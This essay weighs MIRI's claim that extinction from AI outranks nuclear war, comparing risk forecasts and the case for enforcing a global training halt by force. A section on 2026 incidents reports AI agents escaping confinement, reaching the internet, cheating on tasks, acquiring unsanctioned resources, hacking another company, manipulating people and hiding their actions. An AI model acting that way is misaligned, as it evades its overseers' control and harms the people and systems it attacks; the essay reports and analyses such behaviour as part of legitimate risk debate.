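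Whether AI belongs above nuclear war depends especially on the last step, in which the AI kills everyone. Soares compares his confidence in this step to a spectator's confidence that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur. The spectator can be sure of the winner without knowing which piece will give checkmate. The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, thinks that chess is a poor model of the physical world. An AI would have to move vast amounts of material and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing, and he doubts that intelligence alone removes such limits. He complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only "two or three vague paragraphs" on the killing. His objection is strongest against a quick extinction. An AI that people had put in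 charge of factories, laboratories and weapons would have fewer of these problems and would not need to act quickly.

### Counting the same plague twice

Many of these scenarios end with a weapon that is already ranked as a separate risk. Sable starts a pandemic. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (alex wennerberg, 2026) quotes an AI Futures Project scenario in which an AI infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The physicist Michael Nielsen has argued that much of AI's danger lies in the weapons it would make easy to build, whether or not the AI itself turns hostile. A pandemic designed with AI therefore counts as both an AI risk and a pandemic risk.

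How much this matters depends on how the disasters are sorted. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible centuries, 20 end in a plague designed by people without AI, 30 in a plague designed by people with its help, 40 in a plague released by a hostile AI, and 30 in some other attack by such an AI. If we sort by weapon, plagues lead other attacks by 90 to 30. If we sort by who decided to kill, AI leads people by 70 to 50. If we sort by whether AI played any part, disasters involving AI lead the rest by 100 to 20. Adding all the plagues to all the disasters involving AI would give 190 centuries instead of 120, because the 70 plagues involving AI would be counted twice.

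MIRI classifies catastrophes by who decides to cause them, which makes sense if a hostile AI that failed with one weapon would try another. Better vaccines would then remove only one of its options. But Nielsen worries that an obedient system could still help a murderous owner, which could put AI at the top of the ranking even if engineers learned to align it perfectly. Evidence that AI makes it easier to build a pathogen therefore supports the claim that AI is dangerous, but not MIRI's explanation of why.

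### The order and the level

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each major risk would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a narrower outcome, human extinction by 2100. It asked both superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, and specialists in each risk. The figures for both groups are medians.

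| Risk | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Specialists, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | about 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no figure | no figure |

AI ranks first in all three columns, though its probability differs between them by a factor of up to 26. But when the institute asked about events that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI, at 4% against about 2%. This fits the old argument that a nuclear war would leave survivors. In Catherina Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026), Soares says that nuclear weapons "can level a city, but not a planet", which blurs the difference between mass death and extinction. His claim is true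 of one bomb, but AI should be compared with a war that uses thousands.

The agreement on order is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord and many of the specialists had read the same arguments as MIRI's staff, and some had learned them from Yudkowsky. Outside those circles, many people don't share the ranking. The audience at a technology critic's book talk laughed when wennerberg asked why opponents of data centres and people worried about extinction had so little to do with each other.

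There is much less agreement on the level of risk. Yudkowsky's 99.5% is about 260 times the superforecasters' figure, though it refers to one man's lifetime rather than the period up to 2100. In October 2026, Soares put the chance that humanity does not have another decade at "more than 50%". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, has suggested 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, more than 50% without giving a date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says over 10% within a decade. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives perhaps 20% within a single year, but his figure covers any misalignment disaster that stops people from living normally, including ones they survive.

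Views have shifted towards alarm this autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano had long argued against Yudkowsky for a gradual takeoff, so his opinion carries some weight, although a takeover need not kill everyone. The superforecasters' low figure also looks less reliable than it did. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most. That is a good reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate for AI, but not to 90%, since someone can be wrong about how soon a capable system will arrive and still be right to doubt that it would kill everyone.

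Critics can accept that AI is the largest existential risk and still reject the claim that it dwarfs the others, so the level of risk matters as well as the ranking. On Ord's numbers, AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, so a sensible government would work hard on both. The other risks become minor by comparison only if the risk from AI is roughly as high as MIRI believes.

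### What happened in 2026

In *One Year Closer*, a post marking the book's first anniversary in September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien recount a summer of incidents that resemble parts of their story. In May, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their confines and reached the internet. Swarms of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and in July some of them hacked other companies. In a similar case, an agent from Anthropic tried to manipulate people. OpenAI did not disclose its incident until the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was worse than the company had first implied. Gioino reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and that many tried to hide what they had done.

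These events support several steps in MIRI's argument. Systems built with current methods cooperated, concealed their actions and sought resources that nobody had meant them to have. OpenAI's agents were also loose for weeks before the public heard of it, which weakens Kraus's objection that Sable could not plausibly do so much without anyone suspecting an AI. However, Ben Linford's *Anthropic Answers an Extinction Warning By Checking 481 Million Transcripts* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched that many transcripts and found no evidence that its agents were coordinating.

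We can learn much less about extinction from the incidents. The agents were trying to complete or cheat on tasks, and nobody has reported that they tried to kill anyone. They operated on computers, so the incidents don't show whether an AI could overcome the physical obstacles Kaveh describes. People were also able to shut them down. Soares told an interviewer that the Hugging Face attack gave him hope because it made part of his argument visible and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm. Yudkowsky had expected people to learn little from such small failures.

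If the incidents count in favour of MIRI's theory, the quiet years before them must have counted at least slightly against it. Yudkowsky himself taught this rule in a 2007 essay on what he called the conservation of expected evidence. If seeing something would make a theory more likely, failing to see it must make the theory less likely. The size of that reduction depends on how strongly the theory predicted trouble from systems as weak as those of the quiet years. MIRI never gave a figure for this, so it is hard to say how far the incidents of summer 2026 should move anyone towards 90%.

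## Does it follow that the world should risk nuclear war to stop AI?

Someone can agree that AI is the greatest threat to human survival and still oppose going to war over it. Whether a policy is worth adopting depends on how much of the danger it removes and what new dangers it brings. In 2008 Yudkowsky did not weigh the costs of a worldwide halt, because he thought nobody could achieve one.

In his chapter on AI, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. One group can carry out a local strategy alone, for instance by building a Friendly AI. A majoritarian strategy needs most people or governments to cooperate, but can succeed even if a few don't. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. He preferred local strategies, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing global politics. He wrote that giving up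 a dangerous technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy", though fifteen years later he was calling for something very close to one.

### How a halt became the plan

MIRI first lost faith in its local strategy. MIRI (2024) recalls that in December 2020 Soares judged that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but his pessimism was sincere. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because each change doubles the odds. This gave people a reason to keep working even when success looked unlikely. A reply, *Don’t die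 with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted his odds for the sake of argument but described the framing as depressing.

Yudkowsky still saw no hope in restraint at that point. He returned to the problem of a single defector, which he had raised in 2008, and wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world about a year later.

In 2023, MIRI began putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It says it did so because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. For example, Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI thought its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew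 of looked worse. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed, arguing that its greater strength in the longer term was research.

Yudkowsky and Soares also came to believe that people should make themselves smarter before attempting alignment. In 2008 Yudkowsky had doubted this would work, because he expected AI to arrive before biologists could achieve it. A long halt to AI development would remove that objection by giving biologists more time.

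### The TIME essay

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He asked governments to do the following:

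- Halt all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or armies, and shut down the large clusters of chips that companies use for them.
- Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.
- Track every graphics processor (GPU) sold, since these are the chips used in training.
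- If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt.
- State openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

The last two points drew most of the criticism. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* wrongly reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop. In a clarification two days after the essay, Yudkowsky explained that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He accepted the risk that the other side would retaliate, but he still supported the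 taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The headline is fairer than the article, since he does think that nuclear war would be the lesser disaster.

VICE also objected that if China bombed an American data centre, or America a Chinese one, there would be a war. That is very likely true, but in Yudkowsky's example the United States, Britain and China are allies, and Russia is the country that refuses to join. He conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that attacking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary", but he thought the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily. In 2008 he had dismissed the strategy that required unanimous cooperation. The airstrikes are essential to the proposal because the threat of force would remove that requirement, since a strong enough majority could stop the last defector. He did not expect any government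 to adopt the proposal, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

### The trade-off in numbers

Whether enforcement is worth the added risk of nuclear war depends on four quantities. Let *d* be the reduction in the risk of extinction from AI, *q* the added chance of a nuclear exchange, *e* the chance that such an exchange causes extinction, and *k* the average share of living people it would kill. Someone who counts only extinction should favour enforcement if *d* > *qe*, and someone who counts only people alive today should favour it if *d* > *qk*.

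Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 10%, *e* is 1% and *k* is 50%. The added risk of extinction through nuclear war is then 0.1%. The expected death toll is 5% of humanity, or about 400 million people out of eight billion.

| Cut in extinction risk (*d*) | Present lives saved from AI, on average | Counting only extinction (*d* must exceed 0.1%) | Counting only present lives (*d* must exceed 5%) |
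|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | accept | accept |
| 1% | 80 million | accept | reject |
| 0.05% | 4 million | reject | reject |

In the middle case, the decision depends on how much weight future generations get. If losing them all would be *F* times as bad as losing everyone alive today, enforcement is the better choice when *d*(1 + *F*) > *q*(*k* + *eF*). With *d* at 1%, that happens once *F* passes about 4.4. People who care about the whole long future will set *F* far higher, while those who think that nobody is harmed by never being born will set it at zero.

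The middle case also assumes that the survivors of a nuclear war would recover. If *e* included permanent collapse and were 10%, the first threshold would rise from 0.1% to 1% and the middle case would be a tie.

A high estimate of the danger from AI doesn't guarantee a high *d*. If extinction were 99% likely and airstrikes only drove the work into hidden sites, *d* would be close to zero and risking war would achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky made a related point in "Death with Dignity", where he warned against defending an unworkable scheme by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

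The case for enforcement also doesn't need Yudkowsky's near-certainty. MIRI's governance team argues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. If the halt removed half of that risk, *d* would be 5%, the break-even point in the example when only present lives count. The same risk would easily justify enforcement for anyone who gives great weight to future generations.

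In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter accepted the plan's logic for someone who puts the risk above 99%, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts it below 20%. On the numbers above, halving a 20% risk would, in expectation, save twice as many people alive today as the war would kill. But the commenter also thought that bombing Chinese data centres would be "suicidal", which implies a *q* far above 10%. If *q* were 50%, enforcement would have to cut the risk by more than 25 percentage points to save more people alive today than it killed, which is impossible if the risk is only 20%. Much of the dispute over the essay is therefore about how nuclear powers behave.

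### Strikes, threats and retaliation

Yudkowsky's precedent for a successful strike is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online as a companion to the 2025 book, adds the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But fifteen years after Stuxnet, Israel and the United States still thought Iran had a nuclear programme that needed bombing. Such attacks seem to delay a programme, whereas MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

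Data centres would also become harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft would exempt from monitoring any cluster with the capacity of 16 or fewer H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI work. To keep up, that limit would have to drop to about five chips after a year and below one after three. Since an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, ordinary machines would start to exceed the limit after about four years, and no air force could enforce it on them.

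For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, although they say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. However, a single invention can seriously undermine such a plan. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

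The threat of force also has to be believable. Yudkowsky wanted the allies to announce in advance what they would bomb, so that no government would build a forbidden cluster expecting them to back down. This is good advice for a coalition that would carry out the threat. But its leaders would be risking their own cities, which they would do only if convinced that the cluster might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough even to agree to a halt. If both became convinced, many other governments probably would too, leaving fewer to threaten. The dangerous case is a nuclear power that remains unconvinced and suspects that the talk of extinction is a pretext for holding it back.

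History offers little evidence of how such a power would react. A commenter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* pointed out that Israel, a nuclear power, was attacking countries without nuclear weapons when it bombed Osirak and, in 2007, a suspected Syrian reactor. Iran had no nuclear weapons either. The commenter added that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia.

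The book's draft treaty might reduce the danger in some ways and increase it in others. Its members would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike, but the likelier target is a country outside the treaty, which would have made no such promise. Under the draft, anyone who trains an AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A government that only wanted a better coding assistant could therefore be attacked as a threat to all life.

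MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its later draft argues that the world may be no more peaceful without a treaty. States that come to fear superintelligence might attack one another's projects with or without one, and a treaty would at least give them inspections, a way to settle disputes and sanctions to try first. If the treaty prevented more wars than it caused, *q* would be negative and even a small cut in extinction risk would justify it. This is a reasonable defence of an agreement that both superpowers have signed, but a much weaker defence of a strike on a nuclear power that has refused to sign.

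Other critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied that every law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate admits this so that others can argue the law isn't worth it. He distinguished force used by governments under law from attacks by individuals, which he rejects. A forum commenter said that people who think doom is far more likely than most experts do should be wary of acting on that belief in extreme ways. The commenter thought it much less dangerous for them to recommend such action to governments, which would also hear from other experts.

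### What MIRI asks for now

MIRI still wants a worldwide halt and still keeps force as an option. The book's draft treaty would set up an agency under a 15-member council that decides by vote. In the version MIRI published in November 2025, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a "defensive military coalition" and compares it with past alliances between former enemies.

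The November version measures training in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs of more than 10²² operations and ban runs of more than 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Governments would also have to move clusters larger than 16 H100 chips into supervised sites. A cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. People could therefore keep one without much risk that they would secretly train a powerful system on it, but only while the limits keep pace with better algorithms.

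If members had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let them impose sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans on that party and, "in extremis", use targeted cyber or military action, according to MIRI. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the threat had ended. The wording is milder than Yudkowsky's in 2023, but a strike on a nuclear-armed country would carry the same risk of nuclear war. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is blunter and compares the danger of one superintelligence built outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

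Scher and colleagues also reject a joint global project, in which rival countries would build advanced AI together instead of racing. They argue that such a project would remove the pressure to hurry, but its staff would know no better than anyone else how to align the AI. They would consider a closely monitored one later, once alignment researchers had succeeded for years on related problems.

They admit that the halt would sacrifice useful technology and America's lead, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They reply that the risk of abuse is also greater on the present course, since an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips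 and giving advance notice of large training runs.

If governments will not agree to a halt, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. The American proposals of autumn 2026 would provide part of this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three plans in Congress, none of them yet law, that would let the government block dangerous models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, but he opposes a general pause. None of these proposals would stop work in other countries, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even a full American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.
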